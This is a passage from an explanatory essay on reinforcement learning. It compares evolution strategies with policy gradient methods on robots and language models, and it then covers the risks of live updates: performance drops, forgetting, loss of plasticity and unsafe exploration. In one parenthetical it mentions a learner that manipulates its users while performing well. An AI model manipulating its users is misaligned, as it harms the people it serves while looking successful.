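It multiplies each $\varepsilon$ by its score and adds up the results. In the first pair, moving the weights along $\varepsilon$ made the robot walk 0.6 metres further than moving them against it, and in the second pair 0.8 metres less far, so the sum is $0.6\times(1,0.5)-0.8\times(-0.5,1)=(1.0,-0.5)$. Dividing by 0.4, the number of tries times $\sigma$, gives an estimated gradient of $(2.5,-1.25)$. With a step size of 0.02, the new weights are 1.05 and 0.475. If the score changes at a steady rate over this small range, the robot walks 10.25 metres instead of 10.

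The fourth copy walked further than that, so keeping it would have been better with two weights and exact scores. But with thousands of weights, any single random change is mostly irrelevant or harmful, and its score may be partly luck. Averaging over many copies keeps what the good ones have in common.

A policy gradient method would keep the two weights fixed during each rollout and add a small random push to every leg movement. After a rollout of 1,000 steps, it would have 1,000 random pushes and would calculate how to change the weights to make the pushes in good rollouts more likely.

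### What the timing of rewards is worth

The first formula doesn't use the timing of rewards either, because it multiplies every action by the same total. Most versions improve on it by counting only the rewards that came after each action, since an action can't affect earlier rewards. Many also subtract a learned prediction of the reward to come. So reinforcement learning can have two separate advantages over black-box search, and the methods in this section combine them differently.

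| Method | Random changes to | Uses how weights affect actions | Uses timing within a rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | Weights | No | No |
| GRPO with one grade per answer | Actions | Yes | No |
| Policy gradient with a value function | Actions | Yes | Yes |

Knowing when each reward arrived can help the learner even when only the final policy counts. Suppose a writing session in the replay simulator contains 100 unrelated suggestions, each worth a point if the writer accepts it. The writer has an even chance of accepting each of 99 suggestions. For the remaining one, the learner chooses between A, which the writer would always accept, and B, which the writer would never accept. If the learner sees only the session total, the other 99 suggestions make it vary with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The learner then needs about 400 sessions, half with A and half with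 B, before the one-point difference is twice its standard error. If it sees when each point arrived, it needs only two sessions, one with A and one with B.

The 398 extra sessions use only computing time, but a learner that avoids them will produce a better policy on the same budget. Under the offline standard, a learner can ignore timing, but using it still helps.

The argument for black-box search is that it avoids the variance problem that timing helps to solve. As Salimans and colleagues explain, a policy gradient estimate sums one random term per step, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to the rollout length $T$. If rollouts become ten times as long, the method needs about ten times as many of them for the same accuracy. Evolution strategies make only one random change per rollout, so the corresponding part of their variance doesn't depend on $T$.

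Policy gradient methods use discounting and value functions to reduce this variance. Both help when actions take effect quickly. If the effect comes much later, discounting makes it count for little, and a poor value function can lead to weight updates in the wrong direction. Salimans and colleagues therefore recommend evolution strategies when rollouts are long, actions have lasting effects, and good value estimates aren't available.

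Salimans et al. (2017) varied how often the agent chose an action in the Atari game Pong. An agent that acts on every frame makes four times as many decisions per game as one that acts on every fourth frame. Evolution strategies learned about equally fast at all four settings, with each run taking around 100 weight updates.

### Humanoids, Atari games and linear policies

The 2017 study became known mainly for how fast evolution strategies could run. In one experiment, they took 657 minutes to train a simulated humanoid to walk on a machine with 18 processor cores, about as long as reinforcement learning took at the time. With 1,440 cores, they took 10 minutes.

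This was possible because the machines had to exchange very little data. All of them started with the same lists of random numbers, so each could reconstruct the changes that the others had tried and needed to receive only the resulting scores. In a distributed policy gradient method, each machine would have to send a whole gradient, with one number for every weight. The result came 66 times sooner, although the total computing rose from about 197 core-hours to 240.

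The two approaches performed about equally well on Atari games. Salimans and colleagues compared evolution strategies with A3C, a policy gradient method with a value function, on 51 games. Evolution strategies scored higher on 23 and lower on 28, a split that could easily occur by chance if the methods were equally good overall. The differences on individual games were large. Evolution strategies scored 11,200 on Kangaroo against 106 for A3C, but 9.5 on Breakout against 552. Evolution strategies also used about three times as many frames of play, but a similar amount of computation because they needed no value function or gradient calculation.

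On simulated robots, black-box search needed between 0.3 times as much practice (for a swimmer) and 7.9 times as much (for a two-legged walker) to match TRPO, a strong policy gradient method. For the walker, that meant 38 million steps instead of 4.8 million. At 100 steps a second, a real robot would have to practise for more than four days instead of 13 hours, and it would fall often. Demski's view does explain something here, because a method that needs eight times the practice is competitive only if practice is easy to get, as it is in a simulator.

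A year later, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht described an even simpler method in his blog series *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning*. His students Horia Mania and Aurelia Guy used random search to train linear policies, which have no neural network and compute each action as a weighted sum of the robot's sensor readings. Basic random search, which works much like the two-weight example, learned to control several simulated robots but made no progress on the humanoid.

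Mania and Guy then rescaled each sensor reading by its running average and spread, so that sensors with large values wouldn't dominate the others. They also excluded low-scoring random directions from each update. The resulting method, *augmented random search*, trained a linear policy to score about 11,600 on the humanoid, where Salimans and colleagues had counted 6,000 as success. The code ran 15 times faster than they had reported for evolution strategies. Recht wrote that, on all the robot tasks in this benchmark, augmented random search matched or beat every published result he knew of for methods that don't learn a model of the environment.

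Recht thought the only reasonable conclusion was that "these MuJoCo demos are easy", not that random search should replace reinforcement learning. To run fast, MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind the tasks, smooths the contact between foot and ground, which is much of what makes walking hard. Some of the high-scoring humanoids moved in ways that would probably fail on a real robot. If a weighted sum of sensor readings is enough to do well on a test, the test can't show whether a method is good at training large networks for problems that need them. The result removed some of the evidence for deep reinforcement learning but didn't show that it fails on harder tasks.

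The new method was fast enough to repeat with hundreds of different random seeds (the starting numbers for a program's random choices), which revealed another weakness in the benchmarks. Nearly a quarter of the humanoid runs learned slowly, even with settings that had seemed good. Researchers at the time often reported results from three seeds. If one run in four is slow, a study with three runs has a 42% chance of containing no slow runs and a 16% chance of containing at least two. Two teams could therefore test the same algorithm and disagree about whether it works.

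The slow runs matter less to someone who needs only one good walker, because they can train from several seeds and keep the best result. With three independent runs, the chance that all are slow is under 2%. But a fair comparison between methods then has to include the computing time of the discarded runs.

### When each kind of search wins

Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, asked when searching over weights should be expected to beat searching over actions. They measured cost by the number of samples each method needs to get close to a point where small changes to the weights no longer help. If $\epsilon$ is the remaining squared size of the gradient, their upper bounds are

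$$O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\epsilon^3}\right)\ \text{for weights},\qquad O\!\left(\frac{p^2H^4}{\epsilon^4}\right)\ \text{for actions}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights, $p$ is the number of values in one action (such as the forces on a robot's joints), and $H$ is the number of steps in a rollout. Doubling $d$ multiplies the first bound by 4 and leaves the second unchanged. Doubling $H$ multiplies the second by 16 and leaves the first unchanged, provided the total reward stays within the same limits.

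These bounds guarantee that a method won't need more than a certain number of samples, up to a constant. It may need fewer, so the bounds suggest which method should win but don't prove it. One-step problems show the reason more directly. Suppose a policy makes a single numerical prediction from 1,000 inputs, with one weight per input, and the only feedback is the size of its error. An action search moves the prediction slightly up or down and checks whether the error shrinks. Since it has the inputs, it can then calculate how each of the 1,000 weights should change. A weight search changes all 1,000 weights at random and gets the same single number as feedback, so it can't tell which changes helped. In this setting, the bound for weight search grows with the square of the number of inputs, while the bound for action search doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

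*Exploration in Action Space*, a shorter paper also by Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, gives the simpler rule of comparing $d$ with $p\times H$. On the two-legged walker, an action has 6 numbers and a rollout usually has 1,000 steps, so action search has to explore 6,000 dimensions. The paper counts 17 dimensions for weight search, one for each sensor reading. A linear policy that turns 17 readings into 6 outputs has 102 weights, but that is still only about a sixtieth of 6,000. The smaller search space could explain why augmented random search did so well on these robots.

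The rule also predicts where black-box search should lose. Vemula and colleagues trained a network with 21,840 weights to recognise handwritten digits. Each rollout was a single decision, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, learned much faster than augmented random search.

They then varied the horizon in a standard control problem with 100 weights and a single control value, where the rule predicts a switch in advantage from REINFORCE to random search at 100 steps. REINFORCE consistently needed fewer samples up to about 40 steps. Longer horizons favoured random search, as predicted, but random search pulled ahead only at 160 steps, and by then REINFORCE's results varied widely from seed to seed.

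The digit experiment was as offline as the robot tasks, because only the classifier's accuracy mattered, but black-box search still lost. Each rollout had one decision and one reward, so reinforcement learning couldn't exploit the timing of rewards. It won because it used knowledge of how weights affect actions. Whether a problem is offline therefore doesn't decide which method does better. Short policies and long rollouts favour black-box search, and the benchmarks that first made it famous had both.

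### Language models with billions of weights

By this rule, black-box search should work very poorly for language models. For a model with 3 billion weights that writes 1,000-token answers, $p\times H$ would be 150 million, a twentieth of the number of weights, even if each of about 150,000 possible tokens counted as a separate dimension of the action.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026) used evolution strategies, a form of black-box search, to adjust every weight in language models with up to 8 billion weights. They used only 30 altered copies of the model per update, whereas earlier studies had used 10,000 or more for networks with a few million weights. Each copy answered the training questions by always choosing its most probable next token, so differences between the copies' answers came only from their weights.

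The method also needs far less memory than GRPO. The program adds noise to the weights in place, one layer at a time, and later subtracts the same noise by regenerating it from a seed, so it doesn't have to store 30 copies of the model. A laptop that can run a model but has too little memory for ordinary training might therefore be able to train it this way.

The study's main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. For example, it could make 29 from 3, 7 and 8 as $3\times7+8$. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%. In the first version of the study, from 2025, the best GRPO run reached 32.5%.

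The February 2026 version adds stronger reinforcement learning baselines. A different implementation of GRPO reaches 37.8% on the same model, and a variant called Dr. GRPO reaches 43.8%, which cuts the lead of evolution strategies from 28 points to about 17. Evolution strategies still come first on all seven models, but on the other six they lead the best reinforcement learning run by 1 to 10 points. Qiu and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each reinforcement learning run and used one fixed set for evolution strategies, so the tuning should have favoured reinforcement learning.

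The new results also depend heavily on the implementation. On the smallest Qwen model, one implementation of GRPO reached 0.5% at best and another reached 13.0%. That gap is much larger than the 0.9 points between evolution strategies and the best competitor on the same model, so any measured lead over GRPO depends partly on which implementation was used.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the lead and couldn't. They ran evolution strategies with Qiu's team's code and GRPO with a widely used library. The table compares their Countdown results with those of the other two studies.

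| Study | Model | Evolution strategies | Best reinforcement learning run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 37.3% | 31.0% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 16.8% | 14.9% |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 15.2% | 37.6% |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 78.6% | 74.5% |

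On the Llama model, evolution strategies scored about the same in both studies, but GRPO scored more than twice as high in the replication. On the Qwen model, even the scores for evolution strategies differ by 16 points, although both studies used the same code for that method. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation could explain the discrepancies. They also report the best validation score from each run, which somewhat inflates the results for both methods.

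GRPO came first in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. According to the paper's summary, evolution strategies came within 3 to 4 points of GRPO on both models. That is roughly true for three of the four mathematics tests, but on the fourth, Countdown, the gap for Llama was 22 points.

In an April 2026 comparison by Hoy and colleagues, evolution strategies again did better, though by a smaller margin. After 300 updates on one task at a time, they beat GRPO on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. After 100 updates they led on three tasks but scored 68.1% on chemistry, against 74.9% for GRPO. Together, the three studies suggest that the methods perform similarly on tasks of this kind, and that which one does better depends on the model, the software and the amount of training.

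### How 30 random changes can be enough

Surprisingly, a search with 30 random changes per update works in a space with billions of dimensions. Salimans and colleagues had anticipated part of the explanation. If a linear predictor uses ten inputs and someone adds an exact copy of each, the number of weights doubles but the problem is no harder. Once the step size and noise are adjusted, the algorithm behaves exactly as before. The difficulty depends on how many independent directions affect the score, and in a pretrained model this number may be tiny compared with the number of weights.

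Hoy and colleagues worked out what happens in the remaining directions. Since changes there have no effect on the score, each update moves the weights at random, and the moves add up like the steps of a drunkard's walk. The distance from the starting point should be about

$$\|\Delta\theta\|\approx\alpha\sqrt{\frac{dT}{N}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $d$ the number of weights, $T$ the number of updates and $N$ the number of copies per update. In their experiment $\alpha$ was 0.00075 and $N$ was 30. With 4 billion weights and 100 updates, the formula gives 86.6, and they measured 87.3. After 400 updates it gives 173.2, and they measured 173.0. A purely random walk would have travelled practically the same distance as the training did.

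The useful part of the movement must have been very small. The method rescales the scores to a standard deviation of 1, so the average update along any direction is $\alpha$ times a correlation, and thus at most $\alpha$. Over 100 updates, the part that systematically follows the score can be at most about $100\times0.00075=0.075$ long, less than a thousandth of the total distance. Yet accuracy on Countdown rose from 20.5% to 75.1%. GRPO reached almost the same accuracy with a total movement of 1.0.

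The random part did no harm on Countdown, because a change that hurt the score would have pushed the next update the other way. But the training score doesn't protect abilities that Countdown doesn't use. When Hoy and colleagues trained the model on four tasks in turn, its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies, whereas it rose slightly with GRPO. Evolution strategies did better on following instructions, ending at 81.9% against 78.4% for GRPO. With 300 updates per task instead of 100, the model also lost much of what it had learned on the earlier tasks.

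Abdi and colleagues saw a similar decline within a single task. Their Qwen model was close to its best Countdown score after about 200 updates. With further training, its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell to about 10% below its best, while the score of a model trained with GRPO stayed stable. This fits the random-walk account well, since the weights keep drifting after the Countdown score stops improving. But Abdi and colleagues tested only one earlier ability, and they acknowledge that using more than 30 copies per update would make the results more stable. By the formula, four times as many copies would halve the drift but require four times as much computation per update.

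A developer who judges only the final model can stop at 200 updates. The training score doesn't measure the forgetting, which matters a great deal for a general assistant but not for a model that will only solve Countdown puzzles.

### What one puzzle can show

Qiu's Countdown result shows that direct search over billions of weights can work with a small population, which many researchers had doubted. This one result does not show that the method is better than reinforcement learning in general. Even Cognizant, whose laboratory led the study, makes a weaker claim for other tasks. Its web article *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (March 2026) describes the method as performing "competitively" with reinforcement learning on mathematics benchmarks.

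We also learn little from Countdown about the timing of rewards, because each answer gets a single grade at the end, and neither GRPO nor evolution strategies divides that grade among the tokens.

Qiu and colleagues' study includes a weak test of timing, because they also ran PPO, an older policy gradient method. PPO usually has a value function, so in principle it can identify where an answer went wrong. In the same family of implementations, PPO beat GRPO with groups of 30 answers on only one of the seven models. Trying to divide the credit among the tokens therefore didn't help on this task, which agrees with Demski's expectation. But the value function had to estimate progress without any intermediate rewards, so the result may not carry over to tasks that provide useful ones.

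A coding agent that works for hours and passes one test after another would be a better case. Researchers could train the same model in three ways: with evolution strategies, with a policy gradient that uses only the final total, and with a policy gradient that also uses when each test passed. If all three had the same computing budget and equally careful tuning, the difference between the last two would measure how much the timing information improves the final policy.

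## Can gradient descent be run on a live system?

Evolution strategies and policy gradient methods both pass through bad policies on the way to good ones. This is harmless in a simulator, but a *live update* changes the weights of a system that is already serving real users or controlling real equipment, so the bad policies get used. Demski raised this problem in *Selection vs Control*. Live code has to work acceptably well from the start, which rules out random initial weights. Even with a good starting point, he would hesitate to use gradient descent because it can temporarily make performance worse.

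He made the point in passing and gave no measurements. Other researchers have since measured such drops, which have several causes and need different remedies. (The harm at issue here is simply bad performance. A learner that manipulates its users may perform very well.)

### Why a step downhill can lead uphill

Following an estimated gradient is sure to improve performance only if the estimate is accurate, the step is small, and the next situation resembles those in the data used to compute the estimate.

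On a live system the estimate is often poor. Suppose writers accept a certain kind of suggestion 30% of the time. With the simplified reward of 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection, showing it earns 0.05 on average, so the policy should show it. But if each update uses a single response, 70% of updates make the suggestion less likely. The policy improves only in the long run, because an acceptance moves it three times as far as a rejection. If each update averages 100 responses, about 14% of updates still make the suggestion less likely. With 1,000 responses, fewer than one in a thousand do.

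Even an exact gradient can do damage if the step is too large. Take a single weight $w$ and the loss $\frac{h}{2}w^2$, where the curvature $h$ measures how quickly the slope changes. The gradient is $hw$, so a step size of 0.1 gives

$$w\leftarrow w-0.1\,hw=(1-0.1h)\,w.$$

With curvature $h=1$, each step multiplies $w$ by 0.9 and brings it closer to the best value, 0. If $h$ rises to 30, each step multiplies $w$ by −2. The weight overshoots the minimum and lands twice as far away on the other side, which multiplies the loss by 4. Three such steps multiply it by 64. If $h$ then returns to 1, the learner needs 20 steps to bring the weight as close to 0 as it was before.

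Something as ordinary as a new sensor can cause a jump like this. For a linear predictor with squared error, the curvature is proportional to the average squared input, so readings 5.5 times as large raise it about thirtyfold. A step size of 0.01 would have been safe at both curvatures, but the learner would have needed about ten times as many steps under normal conditions.

Live data also tend to arrive in runs of similar responses. A lawyer may spend an afternoon on contracts, and 1,000 responses from that afternoon give the suggester less information than 1,000 from random writers. If neighbouring responses have a correlation of 0.9, which fades steadily with distance, 1,000 of them estimate an average about as precisely as 53 independent ones. That average also describes contracts, while the update changes weights that affect letters and recipes too.

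Finally, an update changes the data the system receives next. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* that a learning agent's behaviour influences what it sees even if the environment stays the same. Suppose a run of unlucky rejections teaches the suggester to stop making suggestions in recipes. It then gets no more responses there, so nothing corrects the mistake.

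Language models can also deteriorate abruptly. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025), researchers applied PPO with its usual settings to problems that need long written reasoning. Scores on held-out problems fell as soon as training began, and the answers became much shorter. The paper treats the shortening as the root cause, because longer answers tend to go with better results on such problems. It links the shortening to errors in the learned value estimates.

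### Measuring a drop

An average over many runs can hide a drop, and so can a final score. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) proposed more suitable measures in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. One looks at the change in score from each test to the next. Another uses the *drawdown*, a term from finance for the distance below the highest point so far:

$$D_T=R_T-\max_{t\le T}R_t,$$

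where $R_t$ is the score at test $t$. For both, they average over the worst few per cent of values, a quantity called the conditional value at risk. Taking only the single worst value is enough to see the difference between two invented learners.

| Learner | Scores at successive tests | Worst change between tests | Worst drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 60, 70, 80, 50, 80, 80, 80, 80 | −30 | −30 |
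| B | 50, 60, 70, 80, 74, 68, 62, 56, 50 | −6 | −30 |

An alarm that goes off when the score falls by 10 points between tests would catch A's drop but miss B's slow decline, although B ends up much worse. Neither measure shows how long a drop lasts. A's drop might have lasted a minute or most of the time between two tests, so someone running a live system would also want to know the cumulative regret.

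Chan and colleagues applied their measures to five algorithms for simulated robots and four variants of DQN on 60 Atari games. The algorithms with the best median performance weren't always the most reliable, so a developer who picks the winner of an ordinary benchmark may get an algorithm unsuited to live use. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) adapts Chan and colleagues' measures to compare reward functions for programs that defend computer networks.

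### When a working policy resumes training

The most direct evidence for Demski's worry comes from policies that learn from a fixed log and then keep learning by interacting with the environment. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) studied 63 such cases with simulated walkers, mazes, robot hands and a kitchen, running each case with ten random seeds. The environment stayed the same after the switch to online learning, so it couldn't have caused any drop in performance by changing.

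In 32 of the cases, the pretrained policy scored clearly better than the average run in its log. These cases are the most relevant here, because the developers would have had a policy worth releasing. The table shows how far the lowest score fell below the pretrained policy's, and how far the highest rose above it. Scores run roughly from 0 for a useless policy to 1 for an expert.

| How training continued | Deepest drop within 50,000 steps | Best gain within 50,000 steps | Deepest drop within 500,000 steps | Best gain within 500,000 steps |
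|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| New data, with 5,000 steps collected before the first update | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| New data and a penalty on unfamiliar actions | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| New and old data and the same penalty | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

With the simplest method, the early drop was twice as large as the early gain. The second row, with a gain of 0.47, is the best choice for someone who can train in private and keep the best version. The last row is more attractive on a live system, although its gain is two fifths smaller. The results vary a lot around these averages (the standard deviation of the drops in the first row is about 0.35), and the averages don't show how long each drop lasted.

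Li and colleagues also found that the value function's TD error on the logged data rose sharply when training continued without that data. In an example with a weak starting policy, the error rose above 1,000 and the value estimates diverged, while with a strong starting policy it peaked near 100 and the estimates did not diverge. Keeping the old data in training thus kept the value function stable but slowed its adaptation to the new data.

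Developers also cannot easily predict which runs will go badly. In *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026), policies for a simulated swimmer sometimes improved, sometimes stalled, and sometimes improved and then got worse. Changing only the random seed could change the pattern.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A network can lose an old skill while it learns a new one, because both depend on the same weights. Suppose the text suggester predicts the acceptance rate for recipes as $u$ and for letters as $u+v$. With $u=0.4$ and $v=0.2$, it correctly predicts 40% for recipes and 60% for letters. Then for a month it trains only on letters, and writers accept 80% of its suggestions. Gradient descent divides the correction equally between the two weights, so $u$ becomes 0.5 and $v$ becomes 0.3. The prediction for letters is now right, but the one for recipes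 has risen to 50% although nothing about recipes has changed.

Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting* when it destroys a skill. It is especially a problem in reinforcement learning, because the agent's behaviour determines which skills it practises. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) describes how a pretrained agent can lose its competence in situations that it doesn't reach early in further training. That competence decays while the agent learns about the situations it does reach, and the benefit of pretraining is gone by the time it gets to the others.

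They tested standard methods for preserving knowledge on NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game. Such methods may, for instance, mix old examples into the updates or penalise departures from old behaviour. Their agent scored over 10,000 points, against a previous best of about 5,000 for a neural network. Because the comparison is with an earlier system, the doubling doesn't isolate the effect of preserving knowledge.

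Sometimes the user wants the model to forget. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) separates changes that contradict old knowledge from changes that only add to it. If a company bans exclamation marks, its text suggester should forget its habit of using them. If a writer starts a first poem, the suggester should learn about poems and keep everything else. A learner that protects all its old knowledge will be slow to follow the ban, and one that adapts as fast as possible may forget how to write letters. Cossu and colleagues add that a model's outputs are typically unreliable while it is adapting, so a live system exposes its users to errors even when it eventually adapts well.

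### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which is called *loss of plasticity*. This differs from forgetting because it appears even on tasks that don't use old knowledge.

Dohare and colleagues used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to show that a network can get worse at learning as it trains on more tasks. Its 1,000 categories give about half a million possible pairs, and a network had to learn to tell apart one pair after another, for example cats and houses, then stop signs and school buses. Later tasks were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant that the network was getting worse at learning. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear classifier or worse, at every step size tested. The results are averages over 30 runs.

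A second test compared a network that kept learning with one trained from scratch. It began with five categories of small images and added five at a time until there were 100. Earlier training helped at first but lowered accuracy after 40 categories, and by the end the old network's accuracy was 5% lower than a new network's on the same categories.

More and more of the networks' units had become nearly inactive. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If its weights drift so far that this happens for every input to the network, the unit no longer affects the output, its gradient is zero, and gradient descent can't change its weights. Dohare and colleagues therefore added a source of change other than the gradient with *continual backpropagation*, which regularly resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values. This kept the networks able to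 learn for as long as the experiments lasted. Keeping all the weights small also helped in many cases.

These were fairly small networks trained on artificial sequences of tasks, and the researchers say that a comparably systematic study of large language models would cost too much. The result still counts against approving a live learner after a short trial. The networks learned well at first, so a trial of the first few tasks would have found nothing wrong.

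### Policies that collapse after a good start

Reinforcement learning can fail in this way even when the task never changes. In another experiment by Dohare and colleagues, PPO controlled a simulated four-legged "ant" that had to walk forwards. On a floor with constant friction, its average performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps the ant failed in every episode, and it hadn't recovered when the run ended at 50 million. A real robot making 20 decisions a second would reach its peak in less than two days and fail completely within twelve.

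Other studies report similar declines on some tasks. In *Robust Policy Optimization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), PPO quickly learned to balance a pole on a moving cart but then got worse as training continued. *Weight Clipping for Deep Continual and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows PPO's performance falling gradually on several simulated robots, averaged over 30 runs each. As performance fell, each update changed the policy more. Capping the size of the weights prevented the decline. The paper leaves out the robots on which PPO didn't collapse, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

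Developers who train a policy and then freeze it have little reason to worry about this collapse. They stop at 3 million steps or keep the best saved version, so they never see it. An agent that is supposed to learn forever can't avoid the collapse by stopping.

### The danger of trying things out

Even a learner with perfect updates has to try actions whose results it doesn't know, and on real equipment a single bad action can cause serious damage. In 2016, Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed safe exploration among five research problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their example was a cleaning robot that should experiment with ways of mopping but must never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They noted that common exploration methods, such as taking random actions, do nothing to avoid dangerous situations.

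Even rare accidents add up quickly on a live system. Suppose a robot makes 20 decisions a second, explores on 1% of them, and damages something on one exploratory action in 100,000. It explores about 17,000 times a day, so it breaks something roughly every six days. Methods like UCB may cause damage more often than random exploration, because they favour actions the agent knows little about.

The 2016 paper suggested exploring in a simulator, staying within a region that engineers know to be safe, or trying only actions from which a trusted policy could recover. All of these need knowledge from outside the learner. If engineers can describe every dangerous action in advance, they can block those actions. The problem is harder when the robot has to recognise an unfamiliar danger without experiencing it.

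When the environment is a person, the damage may be less visible. Gazi and colleagues point out that exploration can harm people, burden them or drive them away. A health programme also gets only a limited number of interactions with each person, so it can't make up for poor early decisions by learning slowly over many years.

### Learning from one experience at a time

Earlier deep reinforcement learning mostly avoided unstable live updates by storing experience and training on large mixed samples. In *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works*, Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues (2024) showed that the usual algorithms depend heavily on this. They made DQN, PPO and another standard method, SAC, learn from each step once and then discard it. Across 58 Atari games and 50 simulated control tasks, the typical result was close to that of a random policy, even with the best of 30 settings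 for each task.

Their remedy, Stream-X, rescales the inputs and rewards, keeps the signals inside the network within a similar range, and limits every update. If $u_t$ is the proposed change to a weight, the algorithm keeps a slowly fading record of the largest recent proposal and divides by it:

$$\Delta w=\alpha\,\frac{u_t}{m_t},\qquad\text{where}\quad m_t=\max\left(|u_t|,\ \beta\,m_{t-1}\right).$$

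Here $m_t$ is the record, and $\beta$, slightly below 1, makes it fade over time. The full rule also adds a tiny constant to $m_t$ to avoid division by zero. Since $m_t$ is never smaller than $|u_t|$, no weight can move by more than $\alpha$ in one step. In the curvature example, $w$ starts at 1 with $\alpha=0.1$, and $h$ jumps to 30. Over three steps, ordinary gradient descent moves $w$ to −2, 4 and −8, whereas the limited update moves it to about 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73. With the limited update, the loss nearly halves instead of growing 64-fold.

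This guarantee applies only to the weights, not to the reward. A network has many weights, so its behaviour can still change a lot if they all move slightly in an unlucky direction. The evidence that Stream-X works is experimental.

The evidence is fairly good for learning from scratch. Elsayed and colleagues had a simulated ant walk on a floor that switched between grippy and slippery every 2 million steps. Over 60 runs, their agent recovered after the switches and on average got better with each return to the same floor. SAC's performance collapsed at the first switch and stayed low. Its buffer of a million old steps may explain the collapse, but not why performance stayed low after the buffer had filled with new data. They also ran their method on a microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory, where it learned to play Pong. Its share of wins rose from about 45% to 97% over 500,000 steps.

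A physical robot had to learn to face in a given direction while people and other robots moved around the laboratory. It was still noticeably off after six hours and took ten to get nearly right, which is longer than most users would tolerate.

Starting from a pretrained policy should avoid much of this wait. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation. They changed the task suddenly and let the policy learn for 1.5 million steps, with five seeds per test. The table shows success rates for the variant that reached the highest peak in each case.

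| Sudden change | Frozen policy | Best test while learning | Average over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with one leg stuck | 6% | 97% | 75% |
| Four-legged robot with goals in a new place | 0% | 85% | 44% |
| Robot arm pushing a cube to a new place | 0% | 78% | 23% |
| Humanoid carrying a box with impaired joints | 8% | 25% | 12% |

(A further test, on a "slippery" floor, used a negative friction coefficient, which no real floor has.)

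The gap between the last two columns is the difference between offline and online optimisation. A developer who could save the best version would get a robot arm that succeeds 78% of the time. Someone who had to use the arm throughout training would see it succeed 23% of the time, because all the variants peaked and then fell back to around 20%.

The frozen policies had almost completely failed by then, so continuing to learn carried little risk. The period before each change is a better test of the risk to a working system. Conditions were the same as in training for those 500,000 steps, yet one variant's performance on the walking task dropped significantly. On the manipulation tasks, settings that had worked for walking made the policies diverge quickly, and the researchers had to tune them again. One method still collapsed occasionally after that. A company could do this tuning in a simulator,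 but it could hardly do it on its customers' robots.

Stream-X also uses each experience only once, which makes it slow to learn from scarce data. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) argues that this family of methods has mostly addressed stability rather than efficiency, and it adds a second training task to learn more from each step. On a live system, slow learning harms users because they have to put up with a poor policy for longer.

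### What a guarantee covers

Some methods limit the loss of reward directly. *Conservative Bandits*, a 2016 paper by Wu, Shariff and colleagues, assumes that the learner has a familiar option to fall back on. The learner may try a new option only if, even on a pessimistic estimate of that option's reward, its total reward will stay above a chosen fraction of what the familiar option would have produced.

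Suppose the old sign-up page succeeds with 50% of users and the company accepts a loss of at most 10%. The company then has to average at least 0.45 successes per user. Each user who sees the old page adds a margin of 0.05 above that minimum. An untested page might succeed with nobody, so each trial could use up 0.45 of the margin, and the company can show the new page to one user in ten. Once the data rule out a success rate below 40%, a trial can use up only 0.05, and half the users may see the new page. Once the data rule out a rate below 45%, there is no limit on how many users may see it.

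With high probability, the guarantee holds at every moment of the run. But it applies to the running total, so a large reserve can build up. After a million users on the old page, the rule would let the company lose 50,000 successes in a single week of bad experiments. The reserve does not help the users in those experiments.

High-confidence policy improvement checks each new policy before anyone uses it. The version that Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh published in 2015 uses records of the current policy to estimate how a candidate would perform. It accepts the candidate only if a lower confidence bound on that performance is above the required level, and otherwise keeps the current policy.

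The algorithm estimates the candidate's performance by reweighting the records. If the current policy takes an action 10% of the time and the candidate would take it 50% of the time, every recorded result of that action counts five times. These factors multiply over long rollouts. If the candidate is 10% more likely to take each of 100 recorded actions, that rollout counts almost 14,000 times, and the estimate depends on a few lucky or unlucky cases. Even without reweighting, under a standard bound, it takes about 15,000 rollouts with rewards between 0 and 1 to get the margin of error down to 0.01 at 95% confidence.

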